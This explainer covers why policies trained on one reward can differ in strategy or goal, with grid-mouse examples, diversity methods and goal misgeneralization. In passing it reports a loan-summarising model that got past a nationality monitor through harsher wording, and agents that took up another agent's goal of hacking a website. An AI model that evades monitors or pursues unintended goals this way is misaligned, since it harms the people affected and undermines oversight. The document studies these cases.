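# Distinct strategies and distinct goals in policies trained on the same reward

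## Many policies for one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and receiving a numerical score for what happens. The program has to find high-scoring behaviour by trial and error because, unlike a program that learns from labelled examples, it is not given the right action for each situation. Engineers use it to make simulated robots walk, to play board and video games, and to train language models.

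A policy's training score rarely determines its behaviour completely. Two policies with the same score can act quite differently, either because they pursue different goals or because they pursue the same goal in different ways. This distinction matters when conditions change. Policies that share a goal will still bring about the same outcome as far as they are able, but policies with different goals may not, and equal training scores don't reveal this in advance.

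### Policies, returns and occupancy

Murphy (2024) describes the standard setup in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses actions in an environment. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Each action leads to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward.

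Most work discounts that total, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. If r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes γ as determining the present value of future rewards.

Suppose a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 by 5 grid and can step up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 on the step that reaches a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, where the episode ends, and 0 on every other step. The shortest routes take eight steps, so the best possible return is γ⁷, or about 0.48 if γ is 0.9. A mouse that wastes two steps on the way earns about 0.39. Shorter routes earn more only because of discounting. If γ were 1, every mouse that eventually reached the cheese would earn the same return.

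A policy's state occupancy measures how often it visits each state, with later visits counting for less. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) defines occupancy for pairs of state and action. The probability that the policy is in state s at time t is weighted by γᵗ and summed over all times. This sum is multiplied by 1 − γ, so that all occupancies add up to 1, and by the probability that the policy chooses action a in s. For a mouse that walks up the left edge and then along the top, with γ at 0.9, the start cell has a state occupancy of 0.1, the next cell 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and so on along the route, while cells off the route have 0.

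A policy's return is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward, divided by 1 − γ. The return therefore depends only on how much time the policy spends collecting reward, and much of its behaviour doesn't affect that.

### Why the best policy is seldom alone

On the mouse's grid, 16 cells lie outside both the top row and the right-hand column. In each of them, a step up and a step right bring the mouse equally close to the cheese, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, deterministic rules are optimal from every cell. Together they produce 70 different shortest routes from the start. Rules that choose between the two steps at random in some of those cells are also optimal, and there are infinitely many of them. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 work on sequential decision problems, restates the old general result that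 optimal policies need not be unique but all share one value function, which is the best expected return from each starting state.

Milosevic and Scherf note that the achievable occupancies form a convex shape with flat sides, and that the ordinary reward objective is linear on it. A linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner, and when two corners tie for the maximum, every point on the edge between them ties as well.

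Corners almost never tie when the reward is picked at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that for any fixed discount factor, almost every reward function has a unique optimal pattern of visits from each state, although a constant reward makes every pattern optimal. If each cell of the mouse's grid gets a tiny random bonus, one of the 70 routes will beat the rest, but only by a tiny amount, and training does not find exact optima. The reward functions people write are also simple rather than random, with zeros nearly everywhere, so they have many ties.

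For these reasons the literature is mostly about near-optimal policies, whose return falls within a stated margin of the best achievable. The size of this set depends partly on numbers that engineers choose for other reasons, such as the discount factor γ. With a margin of 10 per cent and γ at 0.9, the mouse that wastes two steps gets only 81 per cent of the best return, so its policy is not near-optimal. With γ at 0.99, a mouse can waste ten steps and its policy still counts as near-optimal.

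Practical tasks also allow different strategies to earn similar rewards. In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) give the example of a drug that works about as well in several small doses as in one large dose. A clinician might choose between them based on whether the patient will remember to take the small doses. Masood and Doshi-Velez also learned four treatment policies from intensive-care records. The policies chose distinct treatments, but all had estimated values of about 9.33, slightly above the 9.29 of the clinicians' own practice. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself.

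### How researchers produce diverse policies

Repeating the same training from different random starting points produces slightly different policies. Researchers who want more variety have to train for it deliberately.

A training method can reward policies for behaving recognisably. In DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), each policy has a label and earns reward for visiting states from which an observer could guess that label. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, write this reward as log p(z|s) − log p(z), the amount by which seeing state s raises the log-probability of label z. Suppose there are two equally likely mice, one on the left edge and one on the bottom edge. The first mouse earns log 2, about 0.69, in the top-left corner, because being there identifies it with certainty. Neither mouse earns anything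 in the start cell, which both visit. DIAYN uses no task reward, so a useless but distinctive habit counts as much as a useful one. Zahavy and colleagues also show that, because of the shape of DIAYN's objective, training can settle on a set of policies less diverse than the best available.

Their own method maximises the difference between policies while requiring every policy in the set to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best value, say 90 per cent. It measures difference by comparing the average features of the states that each policy visits in the long run. Lowering the required fraction gives the search a larger range of policies to choose from.

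Many methods build the set of policies one at a time. Masood and Doshi-Velez train the first policy in the ordinary way, then train each later one on the return plus a bonus for distance from the earlier policy it most resembles. Other methods train the whole set jointly, which adds a constraint for every pair of policies to a single optimisation. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, compared the two approaches on a plane with four landmarks, any of which earned the reward. Sequential training discovered 3.5 landmarks on average, while joint training discovered 2.0. They also proved that sequential training achieves at least as much total reward as joint training if it requires only half the separation between policies.

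In October 2026, Hedayatian and colleagues published a newer method for joint training. Each policy in their population receives the task reward plus a push away from its neighbours, and the push is stronger where both neighbours perform well. As can happen with such schemes, their exact objective sometimes favoured making a policy worse at its task to occupy an empty region of behaviour, and training then broke down. They therefore hold the weight on the task reward constant. The method works on simulated robots, video games played from raw pixels, and language models learning mathematics.

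A different approach is to vary the reward itself. A single fixed reward always permits a deterministic optimum, so maximizing it does not require varied behaviour. Bonuses for randomness make the optimal policy give some probability even to very bad actions, and bonuses for diversity can rank a varied but poor policy above a better one. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. The policy proposes several actions, each reward function counts only the one it scores highest, and training raises the average of those scores. If there are m equally likely reward functions, each with its own single winning action, the unique optimum is to choose each winning action with probability 1/m.

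In one experiment, two reward functions were exact opposites. One rewarded numbers with the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded numbers with the opposite parity. The policy learned nothing from ordinary training because the two rewards cancel on average, but with the new method it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another experiment, a language model solved math problems under four rewards that each required a correct answer of a different length. It learned to produce all four lengths without losing accuracy. The theory covers single choices rather than long sequences of them, and variety within one policy rather than across a set of separate policies.

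Methods that reward difference complicate the idea of policies trained on the same reward, because each policy earns a bonus for being different on top of the shared task reward. A humanoid may hop because hopping works well or because another policy already walks. The results also depend on how a method defines difference, and a poor definition can lead to bad results, as it did with the mouse's grid.

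### Three mice

Three mice train on the grid, one at a time, with the cheese always in the top-right corner. Mouse A seeks the cheese and moves up first, turning right only when going up no longer helps. Mouse B seeks the cheese and moves right first. Mouse C seeks the top-right corner, whatever is there, and moves up first.

All three mice earn the maximum return. A walks up the left edge and along the top, while B walks along the bottom and up the right edge. Each of these paths covers nine cells, and they share only the first and last. A and C take the same action in every cell, so sorting the mice by their behavior in training will group A with C and leave B by itself.

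If the cheese moves to the bottom-right corner, going up no longer brings A closer to it, so A walks right along the bottom row, and so does B. C still goes up the left edge and ends in the old corner, where there is no longer any cheese. Although A looked more like C before the move, it shares a goal with B and not with C, in the rough sense of an outcome that a policy keeps bringing about when circumstances change. C is a small example of what researchers call goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one when conditions change.

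The example specifies each mouse's goal. Nobody knows a trained neural network's goal in advance, and an observer who saw the mice only on the training grid could not tell mouse C from mouse A.

Real networks can agree perfectly in training and then disagree outside it. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, varying only the networks' random starting point. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They checked the policies with software that computes every state a policy can reach and with what probability, so the results did not depend on luck in a few trials. Eighty-two policies behaved identically and always finished, though many of the 82 ranked the input features differently in importance. Gross and colleagues then gave a longer task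 to five policies that had been indistinguishable. At seven jobs, one policy still always finished, one finished with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never did. At nine jobs, all five failed.

The parallel with A and C holds only partly. These networks learned by imitation, not from a reward, and they differed in how well they succeeded. A taxi that runs out of fuel on its seventh job has shown a limit to its competence, but it may still have been heading to the right place, whereas C takes the most direct route to the wrong one.

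### Measuring how far two policies differ

A behavioural distance measures how much two policies differ. Fu and colleagues sort existing measures by what they compare. Action-based measures compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state they visit, then average the results. Occupancy-based measures compare how often the two policies visit each state. Fu and colleagues prefer a third kind, which also accounts for how far apart the visited states are.

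Their example is a grid the same size as the mice's, with the start in the top-left corner and the target in the bottom right. Two of the routes stay close to the diagonal and mirror each other, and another follows the boundary. A person would call the two diagonal routes similar and the boundary route different.

Action-based measures do not reflect this. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice, is computed from the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. It becomes infinite when one policy takes an action that the other never takes, so it is infinite for both pairs. Counting the share of visited states in which the two policies disagree is worse, because it ranks the pairs in the reverse order. The diagonal routes disagree in half of the states they visit, while one of them disagrees with the boundary route only at the first step, which is one eighth of the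 states.

Occupancy-based measures fail on a different comparison. Fu and colleagues draw two more routes that share no cells with the boundary route between start and target. One stays near the same edge of the grid and the other does not. A measure based only on whether two policies visit the same cells rates both as totally different from the boundary route, because it ignores which cells are neighbours.

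The earth mover's distance supplies that information. If each of the seven cells between the start and end of a route holds a pile of sand, the distance is the least total work, in sand times distance, needed to turn one route's piles into the other's. It is 5.7 between the two diagonal routes, which is the work of moving four piles one diagonal step each, and 11.3 between a diagonal route and the boundary route. The order now agrees with the human judgement.

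The same calculations apply to the mice. The table sets them beside the figures of Fu and colleagues.

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and boundary routes | Mice A and B | Mice A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Share of visited states with different actions | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 0 |

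Counting disagreements gives mice A and B the same score as two routes that both stay close to the diagonal. The earth mover's distance puts the mice four times as far apart as that pair, which is right if the question is how different their routes look.

Action-based measures have the same weakness in environments larger than grids. Fu and colleagues describe a simulated football match in which one player stands idle at the back of the field while teammates attack. The idle player's random commands don't affect the attack, but under an action-based measure, this team differs greatly from one whose idle player issues other commands. A training method that maximises such a measure can therefore raise its score by changing the idle player's commands without changing how the team plays. Preventing this by hand takes engineering specific to each game.

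State-based scores can also miss differences in strategy. In the football experiments, a measure of the spread of visited states was slightly higher for policies that kept passing to the same player than for a set with four distinct passing patterns.

Each of these measures also requires someone to choose which features describe a state and how to measure the distance between states. Masood and Doshi-Velez make the choice explicit with a function that can direct the comparison towards states, actions or both, and Hedayatian and colleagues have the user list the aspects of behaviour that count. A diversity score therefore measures variety only along the chosen dimensions.

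Even a well-chosen distance, such as the earth mover's distance on the grid, cannot by itself separate differences in strategy from differences in goal. On the training grid, A and B have the same goal but are 22.6 apart, the most that any two shortest routes there can differ. A and C have different goals but are 0 apart. No threshold can sort these pairs correctly, because the pair with the same goal is farther apart than the pair with different goals. A finer measure would not help either, because the cheese is in the corner during training, so behaviour there does not show which of the two a mouse is after. Measuring again after the cheese has moved does reveal a gap between A and C, but A and B were also far apart when they took different routes to the same cheese. The distance measures how far apart two mice walk, so someone still has to check where the cheese is to tell whether the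 mice differ in route or in goal.

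## What counts as a strategy, a style or a goal

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. Both head straight for what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it and never move around its edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet, while Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end.

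James also described experiments in which physiologists altered the animal instead of its surroundings. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the movement had a purpose, but James took no position on whether they were right. This flexibility comes in degrees. The headless frog can switch feet, but if someone lays it on its back, it stays there.

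A goal is an outcome that a policy keeps bringing about when circumstances change, by changing its means. James used this contrast between fixed ends and varied means as a mark of mind, but the definition doesn't depend on whether a policy has one. A strategy is the means by which a policy brings about a goal in given circumstances. A style is a regular difference in how a policy acts that doesn't change which outcomes it favours when they conflict.

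Mouse A's goal is the cheese, and its strategy is the route it takes there, which changes when the cheese moves. Its style is to go up first when up and right are equally good. A does this whenever the cheese is above it and to the right, so persistence alone doesn't make something a goal. Going up is a style rather than a goal because A stops doing it when it would lead away from the cheese.

The definition of a goal also has to allow for limited ability, as with the taxis that ran out of fuel. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the capability to achieve it.

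An observer can use these definitions to recognise a goal in behaviour, but they don't settle what makes it true that a policy has one goal and not another. Philosophers have looked for the answer in a system's history, dispositions and internal representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, treats a definition of "goal" precise enough for measurement as still to be found.

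### Goals from training history

On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the function of a part of an organism is to do whatever natural selection preserved it for doing. Butlin (2022) applies this idea to trained systems in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Training preserves the network weights whose effects bring good feedback and changes the others, so the features that remain have the function of producing those effects.

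For a system to have a goal, Butlin also requires its learning process to respond to how its outputs change later inputs and rewards. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from correctly labelled pictures, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so Butlin says it has a function but no goal. When a program learns Atari games by reinforcement, its only feedback is the change in score after each move, and its moves affect the situations it faces next. It learns to make moves because they contribute to reward over a whole game, so Butlin says it has a goal.

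The three mice went through the same kind of training with the same reward. The cheese was in the corner in every episode, so training could not select for reaching one over the other. Whether we describe what it selected for as cheese, the corner or simply reward, the description fits all three mice equally well. A, B and C therefore share a goal on the historical account. If that goal is the cheese, C malfunctions when it walks to the empty corner, as a heart does when it fails to pump.

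*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises but does not settle the question of whose purposes determine a system's function. They could be those of its designers, the system itself (if it has some equivalent of survival), or the people and the system taken together. For the mice, the answer could change the name of the goal, but it would not give C a different goal from A.

The historical account can also distinguish policies that behave identically. Butlin considers a network trained on labelled examples to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The copy has the same dispositions but, in his view, no goals, because its training never responded to the consequences of its actions. The taxi networks that Gross and colleagues trained by imitation would therefore have no goals either, including the one that still finished every job on the longer task.

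Butlin says he is not trying to explain what separates goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. His account gives a standard for judging a policy's behaviour, but C can fail to meet that standard every time, so the standard doesn't predict where C will go once the cheese has moved. Training history is also a poor guide to goals that a system picks up later. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which no human had given them.

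### Goals from dispositions

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) attributes goals to a system according to how well they predict its behaviour. An observer taking the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If this reliably predicts much of the system's behaviour, Dennett holds that the system really has those beliefs and desires.

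This may seem too generous, since even a lectern could then be said to have a goal. If we suppose that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, under which talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. Mouse A meets this condition because its walks to the top-right and bottom-right corners share no cell after the start, but both lead to the cheese.

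On the dispositional account, A and B share a goal but C has a different one, because a desire for cheese no longer predicts C's behavior once the cheese is moved.

Dennett's account also explains why the difference between A and B need not count as a difference in goal. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will react the same way. An observer who knows what the broker wants can predict the order without predicting the movements. Likewise, an observer who knows that a mouse wants cheese can predict that it will take a shortest route, but not which one.

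Predictions that succeed in familiar situations may still fail in new ones. The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* suggests requiring predictions to hold in both, but notes that this takes extra assumptions about how the system works inside. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may whine because of what its owner will believe. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on an ordinary day, but if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the first, simpler explanation gains support.

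### Goals from internal representations

On the representational account, a policy has a goal if something inside it stands for an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act on them. Training does not have to aim at such representations to produce them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that a system which merely learns to minimise an error score could acquire states that work as beliefs, and treats whether it has done so as a largely empirical question.

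If A and B each contain a state that tracks the cheese and C contains one that tracks the corner, this account sorts the mice as the dispositional one does. But the two accounts can differ on a mouse that looks up each step in a table. The cheese can be in 25 places and the mouse in any of the 24 other cells, so 600 entries are enough to list the step A would take in every case. On the open grid, this mouse behaves exactly like A wherever the cheese is, so the dispositional account gives both the same goal. Someone who requires the mouse to represent an outcome and choose steps that lead there may say the table mouse has no goal. The two mice may behave differently if someone builds a wall on the grid, because the table has no entries for walls.

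Researchers also disagree about how much internal structure a goal requires. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a minimal kind of agency to reinforcement learners in general, but holds that only those that use a model of the environment to search ahead act for reasons. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire would allow language agents (programs built around a language model) to have both, but it excludes theories that require a humanlike internal organisation from this claim.

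The three accounts may give three different answers in a single case. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Training selected the mouse for finding cheese, but its internal state stands for yellow things. Learning its disposition would require offering it a yellow sponge and some white cheese to see which it chooses.

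Smith and colleagues discuss a real system that raises the same difficulty, a language model that learned by reinforcement to summarise loan applications. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. On the historical account, getting past the monitor is at least part of the purpose of this language. But the model may have no plan to conceal anything, only a reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it is a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation. They also suspect that such questions may not always have a determinate answer for current language models.

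The historical account assigns a shared goal to policies that earned the same reward before anyone has observed them in a new situation, so it cannot distinguish C from the others. An observer can test a policy's dispositions, and its representations may explain why a disposition holds and how far it will extend.

### Several landmarks, one reward

In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, reaching any landmark earned the same reward, and policies trained one after another mostly ended up at different landmarks. If one of these policies always goes to the northern landmark and another always goes to the southern one, they may seem to have different goals because they end up in different places.

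That depends on what the northern policy does when someone removes its landmark. It may go to another landmark, in which case its goal was to reach any landmark and going north was a strategy. It may go to the empty spot where the landmark was, as C goes to the empty corner. If someone moves the landmark instead, the policy may follow it past all the others, in which case its goal is that particular landmark. A policy that has never been to the other landmarks may also wander because it hasn't learned to reach them, and the wandering would be little evidence of its goal.

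Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025) study this kind of reward in general in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*. They call every rewarded state a "goal state", a term that describes the environment rather than what any policy pursues. Ordinary training may produce a policy that reaches only one or a few of these states, since visiting more of them earns nothing extra. Singh and colleagues instead train a mixture of policies and draw one at random for each episode. They maximise the sum of d(s) − d(s)²/2 over all goal states, where d(s) is the mixture's occupancy of state s.

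With four goal states, a mixture that spends all its time in one scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A mixture that divides its time equally scores 4 × (0.25 − 0.03125) = 0.875, although both collect the same return. To spread the visits more evenly, the method trains each new policy on a modified reward, which is 1 − d(s) in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. If the mixture already spends 80 per cent of its time at the northern landmark, the next policy earns a reward of 0.2 for going there and 1 for going to a landmark the mixture has never visited. In tests on four simulated bodies, including a robot arm and a four-legged robot, the mixtures matched the best competing method on return and visited a wide range of goal states.

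Each member of such a mixture learned from a slightly different reward, so even on the historical account they may not share a goal. Singh and colleagues point out that a robot that relies on a few goal states may fail if those become unavailable. A mixture will do better because some of its members go elsewhere, but this can happen without any member changing its route. If the northern landmark disappears, the system may still draw the northern policy as often as before and fail each time it does.

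### Means that become ends

A policy may also keep pursuing something that used to be useful. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) holds that true agents develop new goals while pursuing the ones they already have. For example, an octopus that has learned to hunt alongside fish may start looking for fish when it goes out to hunt. Looking for fish is still instrumental if the octopus does it only to catch prey. It would become a goal in its own right if the octopus kept looking for fish after they stopped helping it hunt.

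This could happen in a machine trained by Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose a program must pick up a key, open a door and then step onto a target that gives a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the estimates settle at 1 for the last step, 0.9 for opening the door and 0.81 for picking up the key.

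The estimate of 0.81 doesn't include the reason the key is useful. If a network applies the same estimate in rooms without doors, the program will fetch keys it can't use, at least until further training lowers the number. A program that plans with an accurate model of the room would find no door and leave the key alone. The two programs could behave identically in every room with a door, even though the key would be instrumental for the planner and would have become something like an end for the other program.

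Arghal and colleagues observed a mild version of this in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they asked to cross a grid to a target. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the target and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in an identical grid without a key.

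These results do not establish that the model had the key as a goal. In the grid without a door, it left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs and reached the target in 99 per cent. Where two paths were equally short, choosing the one with the key added no distance, so the choice could be a matter of style. The model had also not learned the task by reinforcement in these grids. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, and the model may have taken the mention of a key as a hint to fetch it. Testing whether a policy values something only as a means requires experiments that change one feature at a time.

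### Manners that cost reward

Suppose a simulated humanoid started hopping as a way to get somewhere, and keeps hopping even though it would earn more reward by walking. The more reward it gives up, the harder it is to describe hopping as only a style of movement.

Suppose a version of the mouse always climbs to the top row before doing anything else. If the cheese is in the top-right corner, this habit wastes no steps. If the cheese is lower on the right-hand edge, the mouse wastes two steps for each row between the cheese and the top, one climbing up and one coming back down.

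| Rows between the cheese and the top row | Wasted steps | Return lost if γ = 0.9 | Return lost if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 6 | 47% | 6% |
| 4 | 8 | 57% | 8% |

When the habit doesn't reduce the mouse's return, it only breaks ties, so it doesn't show whether the mouse favours the top row over anything else. When it does reduce the return, the mouse has to choose between visiting the top row and reaching the cheese quickly, and its choice shows which it favours. We can describe the mouse as if it were maximising its return plus a bonus w for visiting the top row. If it climbs when this loses 19 per cent of the best return but goes straight to the cheese when climbing would lose 34 per cent, then w is between 19 and 34 per cent of the best return. A pure style has a w close to zero, while a mouse that climbed however much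 return it lost would be treating the top row as more important than the cheese. There is no natural boundary between these extremes, so anyone who calls a habit a goal has to say how much return the mouse must be willing to lose for it.

With γ at 0.99, even the detour that loses the most reward keeps the mouse's policy within 10 per cent of optimal, so training would have put little pressure on the policy to drop the habit. Small losses can therefore be left over from incomplete training. Large losses are harder to explain this way if the policy incurred them regularly during training. Dennett similarly says that attributing a bizarre or harmful desire to a person requires a special explanation.

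For policies from diversity training, the special explanation may be that training rewarded hopping. The method of Zahavy and colleagues lets a policy fall to, say, 90 per cent of the best value in exchange for being different. A humanoid that hops and earns 10 per cent less task reward may therefore lose nothing by the standard it was trained on, which included a bonus for being different. It may keep hopping after the bonus is removed, but it is then following its training, as C does, rather than resisting it.

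Keeping to one manner despite a large loss can also be a sign of rigidity. The filings under the card keep to a straight line even though they never reach the magnet, which is the largest loss possible for them, and nobody thinks that straight lines are their goal. A humanoid that never learned to walk will hop however much it loses by hopping, because it has no alternative. The loss is therefore good evidence of a goal only if the policy can act in a way that loses less and sometimes does. The evidence is stronger still if the policy acts to protect the manner, for example by avoiding a low ceiling under which it could walk but not hop. It would then be changing its means to bring about hopping, as Romeo changes his to reach Juliet.

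### How finely to describe a goal

The mouse that first climbs to the top row passes through the top-right corner on its way down to the cheese. It may want to visit the top row before getting the cheese, or to visit the corner before getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell which of two such goals a system has, because for any goal that can be described as a list of conditions, there is another with one more condition. Winning a tennis match and winning it in less than n minutes are different goals, but a player who wins that quickly achieves both. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, now or later, for its own sake or to stop being hungry.

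Some of these pairs are easy to separate. If a match lasts longer than n minutes and the player stops trying, the narrower description was right. But there is always a further condition to test, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. There are 25²⁵, or about 9 × 10³⁴, goals that assign the mouse one target cell for each of the 25 places where the cheese could be. These include seeking the cheese and seeking the top-right corner. After we watch a mouse with the cheese in its original place and then in the bottom-right corner, 25²³ of these goals, or about 10³², still fit everything it did.

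Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue against both a formal measure, which scores how well assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and attempts to find goals by probing networks. Two systems can pursue cheese through quite different internal mechanisms, so looking inside a system does not remove the ambiguity about its goals. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it.

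Comparing two policies is easier than finding the one true description of either. It requires a list of candidate goals and a list of variations in circumstances. Relative to these lists, two policies have different goals if some variation leads them to different candidate outcomes even though each could have reached the other's, and they share a goal if no variation does. If the candidates are the cheese and the corner, and the variations are the two positions of the cheese, then A and B share a goal and C has a different one, regardless of the other 10³² descriptions.

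Anyone who runs the same tests with the same lists will get the same answer. Dennett responds in this way to the charge that belief is in the eye of the beholder. He says people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". He also accepts that some questions about desires have no answer. A diner who asks for baked beans does not want any particular number of them, so there is no right answer if the waiter asks how many. Similarly, if a mouse has only ever met one kind of cheese, there may be no fact about whether it wants that kind or cheese in general.

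Arghal and colleagues, who take up Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms, note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They do not expect language-model agents to meet these conditions, and they combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate.

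A finding that two policies share a goal is always provisional, because a new variation may separate them. A and B, for example, might choose differently between two kinds of cheese. A finding that two policies have different goals is more secure, since further variations cannot undo it as long as the list of candidate goals stays the same. But the researcher chooses that list. If it includes "passing through the top-left corner", A and B have different goals on the original grid, and if it includes "hopping", so do a humanoid that hops and one that walks. A researcher who draws up the list after watching the policies can therefore count almost any difference in style as a difference in goal.

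## Divergence when the environment changes

When the cheese moves to the bottom-right corner, mice A and C take shortest routes to different corners. This suggests that they have different goals. By the same reasoning, any two policies have different goals if they behave alike in training but competently reach different outcomes after a distribution shift, which is a change in situations between training and testing.

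This inference has several premises, and each can fail independently. Training must have left more than one goal open. The policies must end up in different places more often than chance would explain. Both must still be competent, since a policy that has broken down could also end up in a different place. And the divergence must not be due to some other difference between them, such as what they can detect or what they believe. These premises are true by stipulation in the mouse example, but they need evidence in the case of trained networks.

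### What training leaves open

Training does not determine which goal a policy learns when a different goal would have earned about as much reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce indistinguishable behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner are ambiguous in this sense on the training grid.

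*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies the idea to individual levels of a game. It compares the true goal, which the designer wants, with a proxy goal that resembles it in training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount. If the true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, but not if the cheese lies on the only direct route to the corner.

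Training can include some levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy and still not determine which one the policy learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that returns range from 0 to 1 and that training finds a policy within some margin of the best return. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than this margin, some policy within the margin pursues the proxy goal perfectly in new levels, at the expense of the true one. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 5 per cent of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.05 below the best, so its policy is within a margin of 0.1.

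The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, so experiments tested whether training would find one. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the trained mice kept running to that corner until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese somewhere else. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mice from pursuing the dish instead of the cheese. The mice that ignored the cheese still scored well on the proxy goal, so they had not lost their skills.

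The share of levels that must have the cheese away from the corner for the mouse to learn to seek it also depends on how training selects levels. In one set of methods, a second program repeatedly chose the levels on which the mouse's total reward fell furthest below the best possible. All of these methods taught the mouse to seek the cheese when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

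### Coins, corners and gems

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in neural network policies in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say a policy misgeneralizes only if it competently pursues an unintended goal and earns little reward in the new environment. This can happen even if the designer specified the reward perfectly.

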